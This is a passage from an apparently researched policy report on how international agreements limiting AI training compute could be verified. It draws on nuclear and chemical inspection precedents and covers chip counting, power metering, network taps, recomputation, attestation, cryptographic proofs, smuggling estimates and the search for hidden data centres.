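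That makes 24 days. The United States, the three European countries and the European Union had five votes between them, so Iran, Russia and China together couldn't block a visit. If Iran still refused, any of the other parties could start a process that would restore the UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. That depends on what was done there. Enrichment would probably leave evidence, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years and its particles are very hard to scrub from a building completely, while a computer simulation of a warhead might leave none.

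From January 2016 until the United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, the IAEA regularly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016, which Iran corrected. The agency doesn't appear to have started the 24-day clock for resolving access disputes in that time. Critics took this as a sign that it was avoiding military sites, while its director general said it had visited every place it needed to. Both could be true, because the agency itself decided which places it needed to visit.

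Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. According to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, inspectors later found undeclared uranium particles at three sites, and Iran was stonewalling their questions. The inspectors had searched partly because of documents that Israeli agents stole in Tehran in 2018. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA altogether after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

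### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody has requested

Since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, OPCW inspectors have routinely visited declared chemical plants and watched states destroy old weapons. Article IX of the convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, a right the nuclear treaties don't offer.

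To request a challenge inspection, the accuser submits its evidence and the location to the OPCW, which must notify the accused at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The accused can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, but only if three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. Neither the accused nor the accuser may take part in the decision. Hesitation by governments can therefore stall an IAEA special inspection but not a challenge inspection.

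The inspectors can't come from either country. From 12 hours after they land, the host must record every vehicle that leaves the site. If the two sides disagree about the perimeter, they can negotiate for days, but the host must let the team in within 108 hours of landing. Including the 12 hours' notice before landing, the host has at most five days to prepare. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, so it ends within eight days of the team's landing, according to the timeline in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006).

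Few governments would accept such a right without some protection for their secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* describes how managed access provides that protection. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers, or ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. It can also limit sample analysis to testing for certain listed chemicals, so inspectors can check compliance without learning the recipe for a new drug. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden isn't part of a violation, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

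By July 2025 no state had ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States had often accused each other of breaking the convention, however. The United States, for example, repeatedly accused Iran in the convention's early years. Nobody can be sure why no state has requested an inspection, but a government that does so has to reveal some of its intelligence, risks being challenged in return, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Each year without a challenge also makes the first one look more hostile.

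The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, but many members have not done their part to prepare. Of the 193 members, 51 had not said where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies a team could use. Missing details like these could matter in an inspection that comes with 12 hours' notice.

Members have preferred gentler methods, which UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes as ranging from informal clarifications and technical help to targets set by the Executive Council. Syria has been the longest test of these methods. It joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile. OPCW staff later concluded that the declaration was incomplete, but for years they could not find what was missing. Confirmation came only after a revolution replaced Bashar al-Assad's government. In June 2026 the new government added sites and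 munitions that the original declaration had left out, though 19 of 26 open issues remained unresolved at the end of that month, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group.

### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, relies almost entirely on trust. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

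Biology is hard to inspect. It has no equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear inspections, because a state can grow a large stock from one small vial. War on the Rocks points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. The building around it may also be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch cheaters and would endanger companies' secrets and American research on defences against biological weapons. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and talks on the protocol never resumed.

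The American objection had some merit. If inspectors can't tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, a compliant state exposes its secrets and gets little assurance. But better instruments would not have settled the other disputes. American companies and officials had their own interests to protect, and members also disagreed over export controls, which some developing countries wanted relaxed.

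### What would carry over to AI chips?

Nuclear accountancy should work better for chips than for plutonium powder because inspectors can count chips, but the large number of chips would make diversion hard to spot. In the earlier example, 8,000 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a year. Suppose a country declares two million chips and 3% of them, or 60,000, fail each year. If it falsely reports another 8,000 as broken, the failure rate rises to only 3.4%, which wouldn't look suspicious. Inspectors would have to see the failed chips, and preferably watch someone crush them. They would also need to add up a country's chips across all its sites, since a limit that applied to each data centre separately would repeat the mistake made with Iraq's two reactors.

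The IAEA's seals have a promising equivalent in hardware that monitors AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that this hardware needn't be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard the seals meet. Ansari also finds that existing European Union rules, like the former American ones, rely on developers to report their own training compute, with no independent technical check. These rules are comparable to nuclear declarations without inspections to verify them.

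The hardest inspection method to replace would be wiping surfaces with cotton cloth to collect traces of nuclear material. Such traces let inspectors catch false declarations in North Korea and Iran years later. A finished calculation leaves no similar traces, so inspectors would depend on the chips' records, which an operator could wipe in an afternoon. Deadlines for granting access would also need to be shorter. The 24 days allowed in Iran would be more than a quarter of a 90-day training run. Even the five days allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention might be too long, because its inspectors can check vehicles leaving a site but not people or their private cars, and a few hundred chips would fit in the boot of a car.

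Managed access would need a different design at data centres. Logging off the computers is a reasonable way for a chemical plant to protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, but at a data centre it would hide what the inspectors had come to see.

To find undeclared data centres, an inspectorate would depend on tips, much as the IAEA did in Iraq and North Korea. The agency's own chemical analysis proved that North Korea was hiding something, but satellite images showed which sites to ask about. The American and Chinese governments probably hold most of the useful intelligence about data centres in the two countries, and each would be accusing the other. Inspectors would need enough staff and independence to reject bad tips.

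Blix's third condition is probably the hardest to meet. The Security Council backed inspectors against a defeated Iraq, did little about North Korea, and could do nothing against the United States or China, since each has a veto. Negotiators could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. They could also borrow the Iran deal's automatic deadlines, but not its voting rules, because China would be unlikely to join a commission where the United States and its allies could always outvote it. Even with a well-designed voting rule, inspectors would still need the host government to let them in.

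## How can a declared data centre be checked without exposing its secrets?

A government that opens its data centres to a rival's inspectors may prove that it is keeping an agreement, but the inspectors will also learn things unrelated to it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this is why arms control is so rare. Each state needs to see enough to trust the other, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. If one state needs to see more than the other is willing to show, the two can't reach a deal. According to War on the Rocks' summary of their work, the problem is worst when a state can't check compliance with its own satellites and the host does forbidden and permitted work in the same building.

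Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. Missiles in silos are easy to identify and have little connection to ordinary industry, whereas biotechnology is deeply integrated into it and its forbidden uses are hard to distinguish from permitted ones. An article in War on the Rocks places AI clusters between the two. A large cluster is easy to recognise, like a silo, but checking what its chips are doing is closer to inspecting a vaccine factory.

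To check whether a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might ask about chip numbers, wiring, network traffic and the training job. They could use the answers to work out how fast the host can mobilise its chips in an emergency, which sites do military work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Even a series of yes-or-no reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The host also has to consider what better AI might extract from the same records in ten years.

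An article in War on the Rocks proposes a design rule called filterability. Under this rule, inspectors should be able to learn whether a data centre complies without learning its secrets, and technical means as well as promises should protect those secrets. The host should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The article acknowledges that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

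Nuclear arms control offers a limited precedent. Engineers built devices that measured radiation from a warhead, analysed the reading inside a sealed system, and showed inspectors only a pass or a fail. But three decades of work on electronics that both sides could trust produced only extremely simple chips, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Checking an AI job takes far more computing than checking a radiation reading.

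At a declared site, the host has to prove both that it described the declared work accurately and that the same chips did no other work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper with several authors from the think tank RAND. Some methods can prove only one of the two.

### Counting chips and measuring power

Counting chips is enough for a small site. In the earlier example, 8,000 chips needed a full year to do 10^26 FLOP, so a site with 2,000 chips could do only about a quarter of that in a year, whatever its operator did. Inspectors could start counting as soon as a host let them in, the cost is mostly salaries, and the host reveals only its capacity. But inspectors would learn almost nothing about compliance from a count at a site the size of Colossus 2, which could finish the same run in about four days.

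Seals and cameras could keep the count accurate between visits, as they do at nuclear plants. Cankaya would not rely on seals alone against a capable state, and also wants cameras, sensors or guards from several countries watching the hardware. People who design agreements broadly accept this kind of monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found on-site inspectors in seven and tamper-proof cameras in five.

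Inspectors can learn a little about how a data centre is used from its electricity meters. They use the power drawn to estimate how much arithmetic the chips did, then compare that with the total for the declared jobs. If the 45 MW site ran at full power for 90 days and its declared jobs accounted for only 30 MW, a third of its work would be missing from the declaration.

Arithmetic per watt varies from job to job, so the estimate has a margin of error, and the same percentage error allows more hidden work at a bigger site. If the estimate is accurate to within 10%, an operator could hide about 10^25 FLOP of work at the 45 MW site. At Colossus 2, which could do about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, an operator could hide 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the run in the example. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with large reprocessing plants.

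More detailed readings would narrow the margin, but they would also reveal more. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which an AI model used readings such as power, temperature and memory use to classify a job as training or inference. It also estimated the size of the model used in the job, which a host might want to hide. The host also has some control over what the meters record, because it schedules its own work. Baker and colleagues list both the sensors and the method of predicting a job's power use among the problems that still need research.

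### Slowing the links between chips

The parties could make large-scale training impractical at a site that is supposed to do only inference, rather than find out what the chips are doing. In training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of text and must keep combining their updates to the model. In inference, a small group of chips can answer a user without help from the rest, and only the question and the answer need to travel beyond that group.

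Limiting each rack of chips to sending 10 MB a second would greatly slow the training of a large model, but the site's customers would hardly notice. If a model has a trillion parameters and the change to each takes one byte, a full set of changes is a trillion bytes. A rack would need about 28 hours to send one set, while an ordinary training run does this every few seconds or minutes. The same link could carry about 2.5 million tokens of text a second, at four bytes each.

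Inspectors would check cables and fixed limits on the network equipment, without having to see any code, data or model weights. This method is therefore one of the least revealing, and five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some version of it. It makes a site less flexible, because a site with slow links can't be used for permitted training either.

It is unclear how long the method would keep working. Developers are learning to let groups of chips train separately for a while and then exchange compressed changes. Compressing the changes a hundredfold would cut the 28 hours to 17 minutes. In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but an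 agreement that depended on slow links would rely on its being wrong.

### Recording the traffic

A host could also let a device record everything that goes in and out of a group of servers, as long as the inspectors never see the recording. The host would instead give them a hash of it, which is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can recalculate the hash, but nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash. Changing a single letter of the data gives a different hash, so the host can't secretly change the recording after handing over its hash.

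Cankaya builds a whole system around this idea:

1. A splitter, at its simplest two glass fibres fused together, copies the light passing in and out of a group of AI servers.
2. A simple device turns the copied traffic into hashes and sends them to both governments. The host keeps the traffic.
3. The host calculates the hashes again, to make sure the device has sent nothing else.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the host feeds the matching traffic into isolated computers inside its own data centre.
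5. Those computers rerun the work, compare the results with the record, and check whether the rules allowed it.
6. A short verdict comes out, which both governments see.

At least three sets of computers would do the checking, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. No verdict would leave the building unless all of them agreed. Neither government would have to trust a chip that the other had made. Both would have to trust the splitters and one-way links, but those contain no software and an inspector can examine them under a microscope.

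Fast AI chips are too complicated for either side to vouch for, so a small trusted device would manage them. It would give the chips a job's inputs but withhold the result the host had claimed. A sabotaged chip then couldn't fake a match, because it wouldn't have the claimed result to copy.

The basic equipment is ordinary. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors*, an Oxford paper from April 2026, addresses the harder problem of showing that a cluster ran nothing undeclared when neither side trusts the other's processors. Nobody has yet built the whole system, but Cankaya's targets are for it to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install.

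The larger problem for an agreement on training is that the design suits inference better. During inference, a tap at the edge of a small group of servers captures the questions and answers, which identify the work. A training run may fill the whole cluster, and its most informative traffic passes between the chips at far higher speeds. Inspectors would have to put the boundary around the entire cluster or tap the links between chips, and engineers are still testing whether simple splitters can handle those links.

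No one can promise that nothing will leak. Cankaya thinks it is much easier to keep hidden signals from the servers below a few thousand bits a second than to stop them entirely. At 1,000 bits a second, a spy would need about 250 years to steal a trillion-parameter model stored at eight bits per parameter, but only 24 seconds to steal a 3,000-character page of notes on a clever training method. The isolated computers therefore need much stricter protection than the servers, because they handle the host's secrets in readable form and the inspectors supply some of the machines.

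### Recomputing a sample

Recomputation, the fifth step in that system, also works for training. During a run, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and logs a hash of each copy, along with the data and code used to get from each copy to the next. The inspectors choose a segment of the log, load the saved copy from the start of that segment, and repeat the training on trusted hardware. If the log is accurate, they should end up with the next saved copy.

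They don't have to repeat much of it. Suppose 5% of the logged segments are false and the inspectors recompute 60 at random. Each segment has a 95% chance of being true, so the chance that all 60 are true is

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046,

and the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. This is the same whether the log has ten thousand segments or ten million. If it has 100,000 of equal size, the inspectors repeat only 0.06% of the host's work. The host has to hand over the hashes before it learns which segments the inspectors will choose, or it could correct the false ones.

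Whether 5% is sensible depends on how much compute the inspectors are monitoring. At Colossus 2, 5% of the site's capacity over 90 days is 10^26 FLOP, so a host could hide a complete run of that size in the false segments. A country with two million chips could do about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, and a 10^26 FLOP run would use only 0.4% of that. Inspectors would need about 750 samples for a 95% chance of detecting a false share that small. The number of samples needed is roughly three divided by the false share, which fits Cankaya's figures of 300 samples for a false share of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

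The calculation also assumes that recomputing a false segment always exposes it. If half the false segments passed the check, 60 samples would catch the host only 78% of the time, and inspectors would need 120 to get back to 95%. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an unsolved problem.

Honest segments may also fail the check, because computers round their results and the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. A machine that rounded every sum to a whole number would get 1,000 by adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, but 1,001 by adding the two small numbers first. AI chips do billions of such sums, and the order can depend on the software, the type of chip and how many requests the chip is handling at once. Cankaya argues that a host can record these details with little overhead and that a different type of computer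 can then reproduce the result exactly. The demonstration so far is a proof of concept on a model with four billion parameters.

If one honest segment in a thousand failed to match, the chance of a false alarm would be about 6% with 60 samples and 53% with 750. An inspectorate that sampled heavily enough to catch small lies would then accuse an innocent host about half the time, unless it could tell faults from fraud. Cankaya suggests that the parties test the system to learn which faults are typical, and agree beforehand on stages of further disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. Those stages are still undecided, which will matter a great deal to any government considering acting on a failed check.

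Recomputation needs the full weights, code and data, so whether they stay secret depends on who controls the computer that reruns the work. Harack and colleagues propose using a data centre that both sides have verified. Cankaya thinks rival states will almost never be able to trust the same chip, so in Cankaya's design each side brings its own machines. This approach looks safer, given the record of nuclear electronics, though the host must keep its rival's computers in its own buildings. Under either plan, inspectors can use recomputation to confirm that a log is true, but they would still need the network taps or the power meters to check that it is complete.

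### Letting the chip vouch for itself

In attestation, the chip reports what software it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, protected circuits calculate a hash of the software it loads and sign that hash with the key. An inspector who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature remotely, and needs to see only the hash of an approved program.

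Vendors already sell versions of this, because companies want to process private data on machines they don't own. Anthropic has published a design with Pattern Labs, a security firm, for AI servers that can read a customer's encrypted data only after proving they are trustworthy. Baker and colleagues think chip features could eventually give inspectors the smallest margin of error of any method. But they consider the security problems severe, and warn that the parties might have to replace chips that proved insecure. Replacement would be slow, because new AI hardware takes years to arrive.

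Attestation is difficult to rely on between rival states because each may distrust the other's chip manufacturers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) observes that attestation moves trust to the chip company's keys and software. Beijing would have to believe that Washington had not pressured Nvidia, and Washington would have the same doubt about a Chinese chip. Taking the chip apart may not resolve that doubt. According to Cankaya, researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in a way that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Attestation is a good way for a company to reassure a customer, and it might work among allies who already buy each other's chips, but between Washington and Beijing it could only support other evidence.

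### Cryptographic proofs and FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof would make trusted hardware unnecessary, because its security comes from mathematics and doesn't depend on who made the chips. The proof is a file that lets anyone check that a calculation was done correctly while keeping the private inputs hidden. An AI developer publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights and attaches a proof to an answer. Anyone can then confirm, without seeing the weights, that the model with that fingerprint produced that answer.

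The obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs. On 2 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype its staff built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's openly available Llama 4 Maverick model, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that one H100 GPU could generate proofs for about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads checked it in about 17 seconds.

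Making FlashProve's proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as having the model read the same text. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this comparison covers only prompt processing. Writing a reply takes more chip time per token than reading a prompt, so the multiple would probably be smaller if replies were included. FlashProve is very fast by the standards of the field. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

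FlashProve's limits matter more than its speed. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, a page or two of text, and hides the model's weights but not its architecture. Its proofs also cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, which commercial services don't normally use. Ticong reports that Anthropic's team checked 192 replies from the ordinary model, and none matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position. Anthropic has announced no plan to use FlashProve in its own products.

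FlashProve's most important limitation for an agreement on training compute is that it proves only inference. It can show that a particular model wrote a particular answer, but not how much compute went into making that model or whether nearby chips were training another one. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include cryptographic proofs of training, but no system appears to have produced one for a frontier model.

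Each proof takes a lot of computation, but inspectors can limit the total by checking only a sample of requests. If a host had to prove one request in 10,000, even an overhead of 95 times would add less than 1% to the computation needed to process prompts. Cankaya gives an example for a fleet of 200,000 chips, using the speed of zkLLM, an older system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. With 100 chips set aside for proofs, the host could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If inspectors chose the requests at random and every proof passed, they could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

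Newer designs try to prove the calculation a service actually runs, including its rounding. Song's FlashProve-Next checks random pieces of each answer, but on its default settings a provider could skip just under half the work and still pass. That would be enough for a customer who suspects the provider of swapping in a cheaper model, since a swap makes nearly everything wrong, but not for a government worried about 0.4% of a country's compute. Lowering the tolerance for skipped work to 10% takes more than six times as many samples per answer. Most of Song's tests so far used small models.

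Proofs without the zero-knowledge property are easier to make, but they gradually leak secrets. *Sable* (2026) presents one such system and recommends it only for models whose weights are already public, because a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, or about two days at 11,000 proofs a day.

### How soon could any of this be ready?

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and say "eventually". The two reports share an author, Miles Brundage, so their judgements aren't fully independent. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence: features built into the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each could verify compliance alone.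 The three that rely on people could begin with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes informers. States could probably evade the three technical layers until much more research is done.

Using several layers of verification should make secret cheating harder, because a state would have to beat every layer every time. If three layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, together they would expose it 87.5% of the time. But the failures might well be related. A host government controls the building, the power supply and the staff, and it can practise on a replica of the equipment for as long as it likes. If one trick defeated all three layers, the chance of detection would fall to 50% or lower, possibly without the inspectors knowing.

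Attacks of this kind are the main reason to doubt the shorter timetables. Engineers can build a tap or write a proof system in a year or two, but a government will want its own experts to spend a long time trying to break the equipment before relying on it for its security. Few people are doing even the engineering. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, counted about 40 people at the first workshop on verifying AI treaties. By May 2026, a broader meeting on evidence about AI systems drew more than 100, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). "A few years" seems possible for equipment that works in a friendly trial, but optimistic for equipment that the United States and China would both rely on to check each other. Neither government has publicly committed to the serious effort that the Oxford forecast assumes.

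An agreement could start earlier if it had a safe way to handle cases that inspectors couldn't resolve. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring of declared sites would be technically sufficient, but their confidence rests partly on being able to switch off any hardware that the other methods can't clear and, as a last resort, close the whole site. Inspectors can confirm that a machine has no power without learning anything about its software, but the host loses the use of the machine. If chips cost $30,000 each, closing the 32,000-chip site would idle nearly a billion dollars' worth, even if the cause turned out to be an innocent fault.

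## How could hidden chips and undeclared data centres be found?

Inspectors can't use seals, meters or network taps at a site they don't know about. A state could declare most of its chips, pass every check on them, and train a forbidden model on the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement would fail first at finding these hidden sites. If dangerous AI came to need less compute, they expect inspectors could still monitor declared sites and track new chips, but smaller hidden sites would be harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and there would be more buildings to check.

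Investigators can trace chips from the few factories that make them, through sales and customs records, to an address. They can also look for the data centre itself, using satellite images, electricity data, purchase records and accounts from people who know about it.

### Following chips from the factory

An inspector could count chips, or the parts and machines needed to make them, at several points in the supply chain. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

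Inspectors can check one company's counts against another's. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of memory and the packaging plants declare a million finished chips. If the memory makers shipped 6.6 million stacks, the companies would have to account for the extra 600,000, which is enough for another 100,000 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip through testing, packaging and installation, refusing almost all transfers outside the agreement, and halting production at any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor. If that worked, no new chips would reach hidden sites, and investigators would only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began.

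Many frontier AI chips have not been traced to an owner or a building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming the owners, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covered only 15% of the chips, though its researchers were looking only for sites large enough to confirm from public sources. Governments could do much better, since they can demand sales records and an agreement would oblige owners to declare what they have.

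Chips are hardest to trace when they change hands. American rules already require exporters to identify the final user, even when the chips pass through resellers. But the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, points to gaps in enforcement and calls for stronger checks on intermediaries.

### How many chips have gone astray?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

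Epoch AI's analysts estimated the figure in two ways. First, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted the total for allegations that might be false, and scaled it up to account for undetected cases. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each might sell. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000, which are fairly close for a trade this hard to observe.

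The main unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. The known diversion cases involve about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If all of those reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 350,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

One of the biggest cases rests on comparing chips imported with chips found on site. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of them went to China. In the largest indictment, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips through a front company. They state explicitly that $510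 million worth of servers reached China.

Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal inside China, many probably run in ordinary commercial data centres, and Beijing could declare them under an agreement. Washington would then have to judge whether the declaration was complete. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, and about 1.9 million including smuggled chips. But the range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million wide, so a declaration that left out 100,000 would be consistent with the public evidence. American intelligence agencies may know more, but how much more is unclear.

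A count by country would also miss part of what Chinese companies use. Epoch AI leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and American rules generally allow such rentals.

Legal exports are easier to follow. The United States requires Nvidia's H200 chips to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan to China, so that it can collect a 25% tariff. The laboratory would be a natural place to record serial numbers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers obtain just under a million H200s. It also warns that the controls depend on audits after the chips arrive, when Washington has little leverage.

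### Chips made in China

The same estimate puts legal H200 purchases at more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Chinese production is therefore still fairly small, but it is the part of China's chip supply that foreigners can see least. Huawei relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which has processed tens of thousands of wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) for Huawei's AI processors, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole*.

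Inspectors couldn't work out the number of usable chips from even an exact wafer count, because many chips on a wafer don't work. Suppose a plant processes 30,000 wafers, each with room for 80 chips. If 40% of the chips work, it makes 960,000 usable chips, and if 50% work, it makes 1.2 million. The difference is 240,000 chips, which would equal 80,000 H100s even if each chip had only a third of an H100's performance. To find the true number, inspectors would have to see the test results, which manufacturers guard closely, or count the chips after testing.

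Inspectors would also need access to whole plants. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. American regulators treat the buildings as separate and restrict only one, though in practice they are a single factory. An inspector with access to only one would learn little about their combined output.

Secret chip factories are less of a concern for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think that plants for frontier chips are too large and complicated to build covertly, and that this will probably remain true for some years. Inspectors would therefore have to count chips at the known Chinese plants, and Beijing would have to let them in.

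### Can a chip prove where it is?

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exporters to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location, and to report chips that are not where they should be. Congress was still considering it in 2026.

Location checks can work by timing a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its circuits, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its reply in four milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is within 400 km of the server and can't be in China. Ordinary network delays make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a nearby chip may fail the check, but they won't make a distant chip look close.

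This way of locating chips is better suited to export controls than to an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Locating a chip to within 400 km is more than enough to show an exporter whether one sold to Malaysia has ended up in China. A treaty inspector would need to know whether a chip in China is in the declared building or a different one, which may be in the same city. That would require servers much closer to the chips, and Beijing would have to trust the keys in American chips.

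Chips that stop responding would be useful leads, but most would simply be broken, so someone would still have to inspect them in person.

### Looking for the building

Seen from above, a large data centre differs from a warehouse mainly in its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Under the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 chips would take about nine and a half months to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run. Satellites alone should therefore reveal any single site that could complete the run much faster.

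*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) quotes a 2023 estimate that the world had only about 500 data centres above 10 MW. The number has certainly grown, but analysts could still examine these sites one at a time. There are many more sites below 10 MW. If analysts screened 5,000 of these smaller sites and wrongly suspected 2% of them, they would have 100 innocent sites to rule out.

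The 10 MW limit will also become less reassuring. Chips' compute per watt is growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. After five years at that rate, a 10 MW building could hold about ten times as much compute and finish the same run in a month.

Electricity use can also reveal a hidden data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW, which is hard to miss in a grid operator's records, and investigators could watch for large generators off the grid. Infrared images can show the waste heat. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking social media posts and news reports about construction, as well as suppliers' records, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides AI chips. They think images and public sources would work best when combined with inspections of the suspect sites.

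Procurement records can reveal purchases of chips and servers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related documents published by the Chinese military, and concludes that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. C4ADS also found Chinese university contracts, including one for a facial recognition server. These records are good evidence about routine buying, but probably much worse evidence about a secret programme, which has no reason to advertise for suppliers.

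Then there are the people. Defectors helped inspectors in Iraq, and a hidden data centre would need builders, electricians and engineers. Suppose 500 people know about it and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

in the first year, and more than 99% over ten years. If fear of punishment cut each person's chance to one in ten thousand, the figures would be 5% and 39%. People who work together are likely to share the same loyalties and fears, so the true odds could be worse. A small site also has fewer people to talk.

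Training across many small sites, which Baker and colleagues name as a difficulty for verification, would weaken the physical search most. If developers learn to train this way efficiently, as the Oxford-led forecast assumes, a hidden project wouldn't need any one building large enough to stand out from above, and inspectors would have to rely more on factory records and informants than on satellites. China has been connecting its computing centres for other reasons. In 2022 it launched a national network to pool computing power across the country, much like an electrical grid, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The network doesn't show that China can train one model across distant sites, which is harder than sharing capacity between them.

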